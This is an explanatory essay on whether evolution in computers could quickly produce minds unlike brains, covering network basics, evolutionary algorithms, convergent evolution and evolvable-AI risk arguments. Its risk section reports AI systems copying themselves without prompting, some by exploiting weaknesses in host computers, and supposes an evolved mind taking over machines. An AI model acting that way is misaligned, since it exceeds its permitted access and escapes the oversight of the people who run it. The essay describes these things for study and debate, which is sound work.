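# Whether an intelligence unlike a brain could evolve quickly in computers

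## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Intelligence on Earth grew out of nervous systems, which evolved by natural selection over hundreds of millions of years. Computers can run a similar process, in which a program copies candidate solutions with small changes and keeps the ones that score better. Lawrence J. Fogel used simulated evolution in 1960 to try to generate artificial intelligence, and researchers have been developing the method ever since. Nobody yet knows whether such a process could produce an intelligence structured quite differently from a brain, or how long that would take.

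The question contains four claims: that the result would be intelligent, that it would be unlike a brain, that it would evolve rather than be designed, and that it would arise quickly. A person can accept some of these and reject the rest. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, discuss a forecast by Kevin Kelly, a historian of digital culture, that AI will give rise to "artificial aliens", minds with traits far outside anything biology has evolved. Kelly expects them to come from continuing work in AI, so one can agree with him and still think that evolving them in computers won't work. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* describes simulations in which networks did evolve, but those networks were simplified models of animal brains from the start. Someone may also grant that an evolved mind unlike a brain is possible but doubt that it would appear this century.

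The answer depends largely on how strictly we define "intelligent". In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) treat cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, which even single cells have to some extent. Critics say such broad definitions trivialise the word. Under a broad definition, the answer is an easy yes, since brainless organisms already qualify. The question is harder if "intelligent" means able to deal with a wide range of difficult problems, as people can.

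"Quickly" also needs a definition. A century is quick compared with hundreds of millions of years. For anyone who would have to react, the relevant measure is calendar time, which depends on how many trials the search needs and how many the available machines can run in a day.

### Neural networks and gradient descent

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. The idea dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Their unit multiplies each input (x₁, x₂, …) by the weight of its connection (w₁, w₂, …), adds up the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold θ. Its output is therefore 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > θ, and 0 otherwise. A unit with two inputs, weights of 0.6 and a threshold of 1 switches on only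 when both inputs are on, which is the logical operation AND. McCulloch and Pitts showed that such units can make up any logic circuit.

The model is biologically crude. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls it "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems work. His example is a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that only signals how far the body has stretched, firing faster the more it stretches. A modern network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

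Gradient descent is the usual way to train a network. The program measures the error on some examples, calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the error, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. For example, a unit might output w times its input. If the input is 1, the right answer is 3 and w is 1, the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4, and its slope is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. The slope is negative, so a larger w would give a smaller error. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 1.4 and the error falls to 2.56. Large models repeat this for billions of weights at once. The slopes exist only if the error changes smoothly, so modern units replace the on–off threshold with a more gradual response.

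### Four levels of difference from a brain

A system can be unlike a brain in its material, its architecture (its units and wiring), its learning procedure, or its representation (the pattern of internal activity that encodes its inputs). Arguments about "alien" minds often go wrong because one side is talking about material and the other about representation.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* differs from a brain in material, being a giant single cell with no neurons and a body made of a network of tubes. When experimenters place it in a maze or on a grid with food at certain points, its tubes settle into short, efficient routes between those points. Solé and colleagues caution that these routes result from the mould's growth together with the layout people impose, not from computation inside the mould.

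The transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and similar language models, is the best example of a difference in wiring. Its central operation, attention, assigns a strength to the relationship between every pair of words in a passage. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, attention multiplies one set of activities by another, whereas most network operations multiply activities by weights, and neurons could do this only awkwardly. Transformers also lack the recurrent loops through which brain activity feeds back on itself. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a "seemingly deep divide" between transformers and systems like the brain that run on local interactions.

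Artificial neural networks learn differently from brains because they use backpropagation, a method that finds the slopes for gradient descent in a network of many layers by working backwards from the error at the output. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote an influential paper on it in 1986, and according to Quanta Magazine, the idea did not come directly from neuroscience. Brains learn in large part by strengthening the pathways they use and weakening the ones they don't, as the psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out in 1949.

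Brains and transformers represent word order differently. A brain holds the recent past in its ongoing activity, so the order of events is part of how that activity unfolds. A transformer attaches a position tag (first, second, third) to the set of numbers that stands for each word. It does not track elapsed time, and The Transmitter points out that ChatGPT cannot by itself wait ten seconds before answering when asked to. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a transformer, which yields one sample of activity per token (a word or piece of a word), with scalp electrodes, which record a continuous signal that researchers sample hundreds of times a second.

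A system that differs from a brain at one level, such as its wiring, may still resemble it at another, such as the order in which it processes speech. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and Rapin, 2025) compared 22 language models with the brain signals of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. For each layer of each model, the study fitted a linear mapping between the layer's activity and the brain's, then measured how well the two correlated. Early layers best matched early brain responses, and deeper layers matched later ones. This held for both transformers and recurrent networks, though the match was partial.

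### The transformer as a test case

Transformers are a useful test case because they fit some parts of the question and not others. Their units descend from the McCulloch–Pitts neuron, and the idea of storing information in connection weights comes from neuroscience, but their wiring and training are unlike a brain's. They developed quickly, from a design published in 2017, and they are very capable. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that he shared millions of lines of code with the proof, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains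 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in the same month the evaluation group METR found continuing exponential gains on tasks with checkable answers, but judged that none of the evaluations models designed for it were useful.

An intelligent system doesn't need a brain's wiring or a brain's way of learning, which answers part of the question. But this isn't evidence that evolution could have found such a system, because people designed the transformer and chose how to train it. The models also learn from text that people wrote, so any likeness between their representations and ours may come from that text rather than from a general law about minds.

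AI models are only partly designed. People chose the architecture, but gradient descent set the weights, and the market then selected among the resulting models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares gradient descent on a single model to the development of one organism. It compares natural selection to the choices of developers, consumers and regulators, who decide which models spread and which disappear. The analogy is reasonable but limited, because these people can see what they are choosing.

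### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, usually random ones. It scores each candidate, picks the better ones as parents, and makes new candidates by copying the parents with changes. The new candidates replace the weaker old ones, and the cycle repeats. The two main kinds of change are mutation, which alters part of one candidate at random, and recombination, which joins pieces of two parents.

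Suppose the candidates are strings of six bits and the score is the number of ones. In each generation, the program keeps the best two and makes two new strings from them.

| Generation | Strings, with scores in parentheses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010010 (2), 110100 (3), 001000 (1), 100110 (3) | 2.25 |
| 1 | 110100 (3), 100110 (3), 111100 (4), 000110 (2) | 3.0 |
| 2 | 111100 (4), 100110 (3), 111110 (5), 100100 (2) | 3.5 |

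In generation 0 the two strings that score 3 survive. The program copies each of them and flips one random bit in the copy. Flipping the third bit of 110100 gives 111100, an improvement; flipping the first bit of 100110 gives 000110, which is worse. In generation 1 the new string 111100 is the best, two others tie for second place, and a random draw favours 100110. This time the program recombines the parents by swapping their halves. The first half of 111100 and the second half of 100110 make 111110, with a score of 5. Had the draw favoured 110100, swapping halves would have returned the same two strings and gained nothing. (A practical program would normally mutate and recombine in the same generation.)

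The program needed only each string's score, with no information about why one string was better than another. The rule that assigns the score is the fitness function, and whoever writes it decides what the search will reward. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, for instance, describes experiments that evolved networks with and without a penalty for each connection, using a fitness function that measured how well the networks solved logic problems.

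Counting ones also gives the search an end point, because no string can score higher than 111111. A search is called open-ended if, like life on Earth, it keeps producing new and more complex results without a fixed final goal. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see several current developments as pushing AI toward open-ended search, including learning rules that improve themselves and evolutionary search over prompts and models. They also distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which an open environment does the selecting. The six-bit example is a simple case of the breeder scenario.

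Gradient descent and evolutionary search have nearly opposite strengths. Gradient descent computes a useful direction for every weight, while mutation changes weights at random. But gradient descent needs slopes, and there is no slope between having a connection and not having it, or between one learning rule and another. An evolutionary algorithm needs more trials, but it can vary anything that a program can copy and score, including the kind of unit, the wiring and the learning procedure. That flexibility is the main reason to think that evolution might reach structures that ordinary training would not.

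### Why the answer bears on catastrophic risk

An intelligence of this kind might arise without anyone planning it. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection takes hold wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread at different rates. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) and the later *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argue that AI systems meet these conditions. They probably do, but so do many other technologies, as the *Overview* accepts, and most of those have never threatened anyone. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that people still set the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage, which he calls domesticated evolution. *The Selfish Machine* is also sceptical about the evolutionary argument, but grants that superintelligent AI "going feral" could be a grave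 danger. The disagreement is mostly about how close AI is to that point. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point to AI systems that have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and to others that did so by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They concede that this self-copying is not yet a consequence of evolution, but it does mean that one ingredient of evolution is already present.

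People might also be unable to tell how such an intelligence works. Müller and colleagues argue that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Ten thousand independent tests would have about a 99% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in a million uses. Inspecting the internals would not easily solve this, since nobody understands ChatGPT merely from having all its weights. Designed systems have this problem too, but an unfamiliar structure would make it worse because comparisons with the brain would help less.

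There may be little time to respond. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the April paper that one of its researchers co-wrote, explains that evolving AI could inherit traits acquired during use and could improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. These are reasons to expect fast evolution, though nobody has measured the rate. The account adds that a system could do harm without superior intelligence, just as the rabies virus manipulates mammals far more complex than itself. An evolving system could therefore become dangerous well before it counted as a mind in the strict sense.

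### Three views

One view is that workable minds share a structure, because the same problems and the same mathematics push brains and machines towards a few designs. Another is that life on Earth has tried only a fraction of the possible minds, and that evolution in computers could quickly find others. A third is that blind search needs so many trials that it will not produce a mind of any kind soon.

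## The case that workable minds share a common structure

The view that minds can take only a few forms draws on convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, lists many cases in *Life's Solution* (2003). Hummingbirds and some moths hover in much the same way, spiders and some insects catch prey with silk, and camera eyes appear in vertebrates, octopuses, jellyfish and even a few single-celled organisms. He concludes that evolution has few workable options and that something very like a human was bound to appear.

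The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould concluded from much the same evidence that life's history would never repeat itself, because it depends on chance events. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* recounts Conway Morris's comparison of evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean. Chance and convergence both clearly happen, so biologists now mostly ask under what conditions evolution repeats itself.

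Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, extends the argument to nervous systems, on the grounds that many of their parts existed before nerves did. Sponges have no nervous tissue, but some of their cells contain many of the proteins that nerve cells use to receive signals. Acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in animal nerves, can be 80 times as concentrated in the growing tips of bamboo as in a rat's brain. Voltage-gated sodium channels, the pores that carry nerve impulses, evolved separately in animals, bacteria and other single-celled organisms. His later book *The Runes of Evolution* treats limbs, brains and intelligence as "almost guaranteed" on any Earth-like planet, according to the University of Cambridge. A summary of his lecture *Eyes to See, Brains to Think* (2024) suggests that minds "may be not only universal, but also the same".

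Why Evolution Is True's *Paleobiologist Simon Conway Morris gives evidence for God from evolution* (2012) objects that complex human intelligence evolved only once, like the elephant's trunk, so it is not an example of convergence. Birds and octopuses partly answer this objection, because they evolved some of the same abilities separately. But they too began with nerve cells, which Conway Morris himself says occur in only one branch of life. Klimentidis (2012), in *On the Limits of Diversity*, similarly notes that the organisms in such comparisons share a common origin. Repeated cleverness within one branch shows what nerve cells tend to lead to, but not what a mind needs. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* also points out that similar traits may evolve through distinct genetic mechanisms, so they need not be alike inside.

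Comparing brains with machines avoids the problem of common descent, since no computer inherited its design from an animal. But the people who built the machines had often studied brains. Solé and Seoane discuss five principles that brains and machines share, and attribute the similarities partly to constraints and partly to imitation. Only the similarities that constraints produced are evidence about how some other mind would have to be built.

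### Threshold units and layers

The simplest of the five is the McCulloch–Pitts unit, which switches on when its weighted inputs exceed a threshold. Solé and Seoane's formula for it adds time, so that the output of one unit can be another's input at the next moment:

Sᵢ(t + 1) = σ( Σⱼ ωᵢⱼ Sⱼ(t) − θᵢ )

Here Sⱼ(t) is the state of unit j at time t (1 for firing, 0 for resting), ωᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i, θᵢ is the threshold of unit i, and σ returns 1 if its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. Weights can be negative, so one unit can keep another from firing. For example, a unit with a threshold of 0.5 and three inputs of weights 1, 1 and −2 fires if either of the first two inputs is on and the third is off. If the third is on, the sum is at most 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the unit stays at rest. A smoother version replaces the step with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−βx)), which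 approaches a step as β grows.

The likeness between artificial units and nerve cells is mostly copying, since McCulloch and Pitts modelled the unit on nerve cells and modern networks inherited it. Gene regulation is a more independent case. The genes in a cell switch one another on and off, and their responses also have something like a threshold, although the molecules are quite different from those in a nerve cell.

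There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If every unit passed on a weighted sum of its inputs, a network of any depth could do no more than a single weighted sum, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. A network that does more needs some part that responds out of proportion to its input. A threshold does this, but so do many other responses, including multiplying one activity by another, as a transformer does. Because threshold units can make up any logic circuit, their presence puts almost no limit on the circuit's design.

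Hierarchical processing is a better candidate. The visual system works in stages. Cells in the retina pick out edges, cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to bars of light at particular angles, and later areas combine these into shapes and then objects. Engineers borrowed this layout for the convolutional network, in which each layer scans the previous layer's output for local patterns. Training determined much of what the layers detect. In networks trained to recognise objects, researchers found units whose activity correlated with that of neurons in the human visual system during the same task. Networks that learn from sounds similarly predict activity in the auditory cortex.

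Solé and Seoane suggest that the explanation may lie in the images. Stephens and colleagues analysed natural images with methods from statistical physics and found that edge-detecting filters capture the images' simplest and most salient features. A layered system that learns from pictures of the world will therefore probably start with edges, whoever or whatever built it. This constraint comes from the input, and a mind that evolved on network traffic would encounter other regularities. Some researchers also argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions (the contravariance principle). If so, systems should become more alike as they become more capable.

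### Wiring cost and Rent's rule

Long wires cost space and energy in a skull as they do on a chip. Rent's rule describes how the wiring of a well-packed system grows with its size. Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo (2017), in *A method for validating Rent's rule for technological and biological networks*, trace it to two internal IBM memoranda of 1960. In Solé and Seoane's notation it is

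C = ⟨k⟩Nᵖ

where N is the number of components in some part of the system, C is the number of connections between that part and the rest, ⟨k⟩ is the average number of connections per component, and p is the Rent exponent, between 0 and 1. If ⟨k⟩ is 4 and p is 0.8, a block of 100 components has about 159 outside connections and a block of 1,000 has about 1,005. The block is ten times larger but has only 6.3 times as many connections. For comparison, a three-dimensional grid in which each component connects only to its neighbours has an exponent of 2/3, because outside connections must cross the surface of the block. A higher exponent means more long-range wiring.

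Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, compared a benchmark chip with the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and two maps of the human brain. One map came from ordinary MRI scans of 259 people, the other from diffusion imaging, which traces nerve fibres, in five people. They cut each network into halves, quarters and so on, severing as few connections as possible, and counted those that crossed each cut. They repeated this on copies with random wiring and on copies rewired to make the connections as short as they could.

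| Network | Observed exponent | Random wiring | Shortest wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip (440 components) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Worm (277 neurons) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Human brain, MRI (104 regions) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Human brain, diffusion imaging (1,000 regions) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The observed exponents are close together and roughly fit the 0.8 that Solé and Seoane give for both brains and chips. (Bassett and colleagues also counted the connections that leave randomly placed boxes in physical space, which gives a wider spread, from 0.74 for the worm to 0.90 for the chip.) Agreement near 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because random wiring gives much the same number, and the worm's exponent differs from the random one by less than the margin of error. Comparing the networks with the shortest possible wiring is more informative, because it shows that brains and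 chips both use more wire than they strictly need. Bassett and colleagues suggest that the extra wire allows richer connections. They could also use the exponents from human brains to predict how the volume of white matter, the brain's wiring, grows with the volume of grey matter in mammals from the mouse opossum to the sea lion.

Chip designers did not copy any of this from brains. They try to save wire, and their circuits follow Rent's rule without anyone telling them to make it so. Of the five likenesses, this is the clearest product of constraint. But it does little for the argument, because the rule has little to do with minds and also appears in systems that don't think. With one standard method, Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues obtained an exponent of 0.67 for the worm, 0.73 for the power grid of the western United States and 0.76 for a network of yeast proteins. *A connectome and analysis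 of the adult Drosophila central brain* describes the rule as holding almost regardless of what a system computes, and *The fractal brain* adds that it seems to arise wherever a system saves space or wire.

The constraint is also weaker in software. A network stored as numbers in a computer's memory can connect any two units with about equal ease, at least until it spans many chips. Solé and Seoane propose using the rule as a test. Machine-designed circuits might begin to break it, which would be a sign that the machines had reached new kinds of design.

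### Memory, decisions and learning

Brains and networks resemble each other in how their activity changes over time. An attractor is a state that a system returns to after a small push, as a marble settles back to the bottom of a bowl. A limit cycle is a loop of states that the system repeats. A saddle is a balance point that draws the system in from some directions and pushes it away in others, so a slight difference decides where the system ends up. A resting neuron sits at an attractor. The effect of a weak input fades, but a stronger input carries the neuron past a saddle and around a loop, and this loop is a spike. These elements can combine in only a few ways, so real neurons fall into a few types.

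Sussillo and Barak found the same elements in artificial networks in 2013. One network had to remember whether the last signal on each of three inputs was +1 or −1, which makes eight combinations. After training, it had an attractor for each combination and saddles that channelled activity towards one attractor or another, though nobody had built these in. Researchers found a similar arrangement when they combined brain recordings with network models of a decision task.

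A system that keeps a memory in its own changing activity needs, almost as a matter of logic, states that hold steady and boundaries between them. But even an ordinary electronic memory cell, which stores one bit, has two stable states with a balance point between them. A mind can avoid the requirement by keeping its memory somewhere else, as a transformer does when it looks back at stored text.

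Learning to learn is the most brain-like ability of the five. In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, two loops of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) seem to work together. The outer loop learns what a broad class of situations has in common. The inner loop identifies the current situation from very few examples and stores the answer in temporary neural activity, without changing any connections. Language models likewise learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed.

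But brains and machines also differ greatly in how they learn. Both must solve the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which connections, or which earlier actions, led to a result. A brain could run ordinary backpropagation only if each connection had an exactly matching return path. Simulated networks can learn with fixed random return paths, because they first adapt until the scrambled signals become useful and then learn as usual. In mice, neurons that fire at particular places replay a recent walk through a maze in reverse, which may pass credit back from the reward to the steps that led there. Credit assignment therefore has several workable solutions, and Solé and Seoane concede that what researchers know about learning does not yet form a single account.

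### What blind search can improve

So far the constraints have come from what a mind has to do. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, considers what kinds of design random changes can improve. His model is the chemistry of single-celled organisms, which use considerable resources to make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. Many different sets of enzymes can do the same job, so a mutation can change the set without ruining the cell, and evolution is less likely to get stuck. In a toy version with logic circuits, new functions can evolve with sixteen gates but not with four. Skeletons, which have no spare bones to take on new roles, adapt slowly.

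Hanson suspects that the human brain is more like the enzymes, with an extra-large toolbox of mental modules that can connect in many ways. This would explain why people use less of the brain as they get better at a task, and why other parts can often take over when one is damaged. He guesses that for many single jobs, you could remove 50 to 90% of a simulated brain without hurting performance much.

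Hanson's reasoning could support the claim that few designs are possible, though he does not make that claim himself. If blind search improves only designs with plenty of spare parts, an evolved mind in a computer would need spare parts too, even if its tasks had nothing in common with ours. Its tools could still be of any kind. Hanson expects the collection to have little overall structure, and two large, loosely organised collections can have no tools in common. He expects AI that people develop by largely random search to improve fairly steadily as tools accumulate, with jumps when one tool is unusually powerful or a collection becomes just good enough for an important job.

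### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. Any intelligent system has to solve certain problems, such as telling objects apart, remembering, deciding and learning from results.
2. Mathematics, physical costs and the regularities of the world leave few efficient solutions to these problems.
3. Brains use those solutions.
4. Evolutionary search tends to end at efficient solutions that it can reach by small steps.
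5. An evolutionary search in computers that produced intelligence would therefore probably produce something organised like a brain.
6. A radically different architecture is therefore unlikely to arise quickly.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that efficient solutions are few, and the evidence supports that claim only under particular conditions: physical wires, natural images, and memory held in ongoing activity. Michael Ruse's review of *Life's Solution* (2004) discusses an example of how much conditions matter. Animals have legs, wings and fins but no wheels. Wheels carry loads very efficiently, but they need flat, hard ground, which is rare in nature. Once people built roads, wheels became the obvious choice. Computers might make some other kind of mind practical in the same way.

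Solé and Seoane take a further reason to expect narrow limits from the evolutionary biologist Pere Alberch. The deformities of embryos that fail to develop fall into orderly types, even though selection does not shape them. This suggests that the way bodies grow restricts what can appear even before selection acts. Solé and Seoane think the range of alien minds might be just as limited. However, Alberch's types belong to animal embryos, and a program that builds networks by different rules would have different limits.

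The phrase "organised like a brain" is also ambiguous. If it means having nonlinear units, layers and stable states, the argument is plausible, but it leaves room for systems as different as a cortex and a transformer. If it means having the brain's actual wiring and way of learning, transformers work without them, though evolution might still favour them. Solé and Seoane answer their own question about alien minds with "Yes and no". They accept that systems designed or evolved in computers can depart from biology, but doubt that autonomous minds can, since they expect such minds to need bodies and an evolutionary history. Since they wrote that in 2022, language models have become able to prove famous theorems without a body, although that is not the same as autonomy.

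### Which comes first and how long it takes

Even if everything up to the fifth step is right, the last step does not follow, because convergence is evidence about which design a search finds first, not about how long it would take to find another.

Richard Lenski and colleagues kept twelve initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving for tens of thousands of generations. After more than 30,000 generations, one population gained the ability to feed on citrate. This looks like evidence for chance, but Conway Morris replies that the vast majority of other microbes can already use citrate, so the accident is of only "parochial relevance". He may well be right that the ability is easy for life in general to evolve, but that would not have helped anyone predict when this population would evolve it.

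A calculation with invented numbers makes the same point about minds. Suppose that non-brain designs turn up 1,000 times less often per trial than brain-like ones, and that computers run trials a million times faster than nature did. If brains took a time T to evolve in nature, the expected time for a non-brain mind in computers is

T × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = T ÷ 1,000

In computers, an intelligence unlike a brain would still evolve in a thousandth of the time brains took in nature, and a brain-like mind would evolve in a millionth of the time brains took. The brain-like mind would come first about 999 times in 1,000. Evolution could therefore converge almost perfectly on brain-like minds even if the alternative evolved quickly by nature's standards.

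A thousandth of T may still be a long time. If T is 500 million years, the non-brain mind takes 500,000 years. To produce it within a century, trials would have to run five billion times faster than in nature, compared with five million times faster for a brain-like mind.

The example assumes that a trial in a computer is as likely to succeed as a trial in nature. The chance is probably much lower for a simulated creature in a bare world, and a richer world requires more computation per trial. The example also assumes that the chance stays the same, whereas real evolution builds on what came before, and some designs may be impossible to reach through small changes alone. Finally, it assumes that the search continues after a brain-like mind appears. Defenders of convergence could reasonably dispute this, since people might stop the search once they had what they wanted, or the first mind might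 take over the computers on which the others would have evolved.

Nobody knows the real value of the thousandfold handicap, and counting cases of convergence is a poor way to find it. Even if ten fully independent origins of intelligence had all produced brains, the true share of non-brain minds could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the share is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 independent origins, all producing brains. Life on Earth offers far fewer, and the best-known cases all started from nerve cells, so they aren't fully independent.

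## The case that evolution in computers could quickly produce other kinds of mind

The opposite view is also possible because there are so few independent cases. Every intelligent animal on Earth comes from the one branch of life that has nerve cells, so intelligence may involve brains only because that branch evolved it first.

Gould made this kind of argument about animals. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he imagined rewinding the history of life to an early point and letting it run again. His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a bed of Canadian fossils about 508 million years old, in which he saw more basic body plans than exist today. Most of those lineages died out, and he found nothing in their anatomy to explain why the others survived. He argued that a slightly different run would have spared different animals, and all later animals would have evolved from those. Palaeontologists have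 since placed many of the oddest fossils close to living groups, which weakens his evidence about body plans more than his argument about chance.

Contingency alone does not lead to other kinds of mind. If evolution were rerun and brains did not appear, there might be no intelligence at all, and Gould doubted that anything like human intelligence would evolve a second time. But people can choose what evolution in a computer rewards. If they reward problem-solving and the search succeeds, chance will mostly affect which kind of problem-solver evolves.

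Kelly, whose forecast of "artificial aliens" Solé and Seoane discuss, argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, not a single scale on which minds can be ranked. In his view, machines already exceed people in some of these abilities, such as arithmetic, but lack others. Human thought would then be one of a great many possible mixtures, and he expects engineers who combine the abilities differently to make minds unlike ours. He may be right about that, but a mind with strange abilities could still have a familiar architecture, just as two computers with identical chips can run quite different programs.

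### A map with empty regions

Solé and colleagues try to chart the range of possible minds with a method from biology, the morphospace. Researchers choose a few traits as axes, plot the known forms along them and look for empty regions. The first map covers systems without a brain, from bacteria and the immune system to xenobots, which are tiny robots built from living cells. The second covers animals with nervous systems, along with robots and AI programs. The third covers pairs of a person and an AI system, arranged by how complex the AI is, how much the person controls the exchange and how much information passes between them. All three maps have clusters of real systems separated by large gaps.

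Evolution leaves gaps because it builds on whatever came before, favours designs that save energy, and keeps only what works in some ecological setting. Experimenters also leave gaps because they prefer materials, timescales and methods of control that they already know. Solé and colleagues conclude that the empty regions of the first map "do not indicate impossible forms of cognition". They are more careful about such maps in general, noting that some regions may be out of reach because no evolutionary path leads there, physics or chemistry rules them out, or a system of that kind would fall apart.

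Only some of these explanations would apply to a computer. An animal's energy budget and the accidents of its ancestry don't limit software, but a design that is unstable in principle would probably be unstable in a computer too. One gap, the part of the third map for complex AI and rich conversation, was nearly empty until large language models filled it. That gap existed because nobody had yet built the right system, although people, rather than an evolutionary search, produced the models that filled it.

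The second map has a more stubborn gap. Its artificial systems score high on computation and low on agency, which Solé and colleagues define by how much a system's own choices matter for its continued existence:

J(π) = E[ ∫₀ᵀ V(x(t), E(t)) dt ]  and  A = |∂J/∂π|

V measures how far the system is from breaking down, given its own state x and the state of its surroundings E(t). The policy π is the rule by which it chooses actions. J is the expected total of V over a period T, and the agency A is how strongly J responds to a change of policy. A bacterium that swims away from food will starve, so its agency is high. A chess program stays on the disk whether it wins or loses, so its agency is close to zero. People can pause, copy and restart such a program without any loss to it. An evolutionary process could give programs agency by this definition, by making their survival depend on how they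 behave.

The maps are weaker evidence about structure. They place systems relative to one another, without units, so they cannot show how large the unexplored space is. Some of the axes depend on one another, which may make certain combinations impossible. None of the axes represents architecture, so an ordinary neural network could fill the gap in agency if its survival depended on its actions.

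Solé and colleagues also point out that the way genes build bodies strongly constrains evolution in nature. Alberch saw this limit in deformed embryos. A programmer can escape it by choosing another way to turn inherited instructions into a working system. It is less clear whether this helps, because Solé and colleagues are unsure that systems which never grow or develop can become as complex as organisms.

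Evolution in computers has a vast number of programs to search. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, calculates that a terabyte of memory could hold any of about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion different programs. Nearly all of them would crash or loop forever, and only a minuscule fraction would be AI systems able to design successors. He reasons that there are probably still many such systems. That is probably right, but a great many of them could be trivial variants of a single design.

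### Why evolution could run faster in computers

People have expected machines to evolve for almost as long as there has been a theory of evolution. *The Selfish Machine* quotes the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world". The current case relies on particular mechanisms, whereas early forecasts often assumed that evolution pushes everything towards perfection. In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think it may soon emerge from current trends.

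The simplest reason evolution could be fast in computers is that generations can be short. A program that takes one minute to copy, test and select goes through about 525,600 generations in a year. Humans, at 25 years per generation, would need about 13 million years to go through as many. This advantage depends on how long each test takes. If each candidate has to train for a month before anyone can score it, there are only twelve generations in a year, fewer than fruit flies have.

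AI can also pass on what it learns. An animal's offspring inherit its genes but must learn everything else again. Suppose inherited changes add one point of skill per generation and each individual learns another five points during its life. After ten generations, an animal has inherited ten points and learns five, for a total of fifteen. If every copy of a program also starts with what its parent learned, then after ten generations the newest copy has inherited sixty points and learns five, for a total of sixty-five. Real learning slows down as it goes, so the true advantage would be smaller. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point to a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Those revisions are stored as text and code, which anyone can copy.

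Lineages can also borrow whole working parts. Bacteria do this when they pick up a resistance gene from an unrelated species, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model might predict which function it needs in order to spread, then find and add code that provides it. Model developers can already move parts around using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change what a large model does, and merges, which combine the weights of several models. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that Müller and colleagues also compare this borrowing to cancer, which takes over developmental programs that the body already has. Copying a finished function takes one step, which can save an enormous number of trials. If a function needs three changes that are useless separately, and each has a one in a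 thousand chance, all three turn up together once in a billion trials.

The remaining mechanism is design, in which an AI system works out an improvement instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Harris expects that an advanced system could, in a single generation, design a successor that has little in common with it. This is the most promising route to an unfamiliar mind because it does not require every intermediate form to work.

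Large leaps do not guarantee progress, however. Harris starts from an equation for how the average fitness ⟨f⟩ of a population, meaning its average reproductive success, changes in one generation:

⟨f⟩ₙₑₓₜ − ⟨f⟩ₙₒw = Var(f)/⟨f⟩ₙₒw + D

Var(f) is the variance of fitness in the present population. D is the average change in fitness from parent to offspring, weighted by how much each parent reproduces. Suppose half the population has a fitness of 1 and the other half 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection alone raises the average by ½, to 2.5. If the offspring are on average 0.8 less fit than their parents, the new average is only 1.7. Small mutations keep D small, while a complete redesign every generation can make it large, whether positive or negative.

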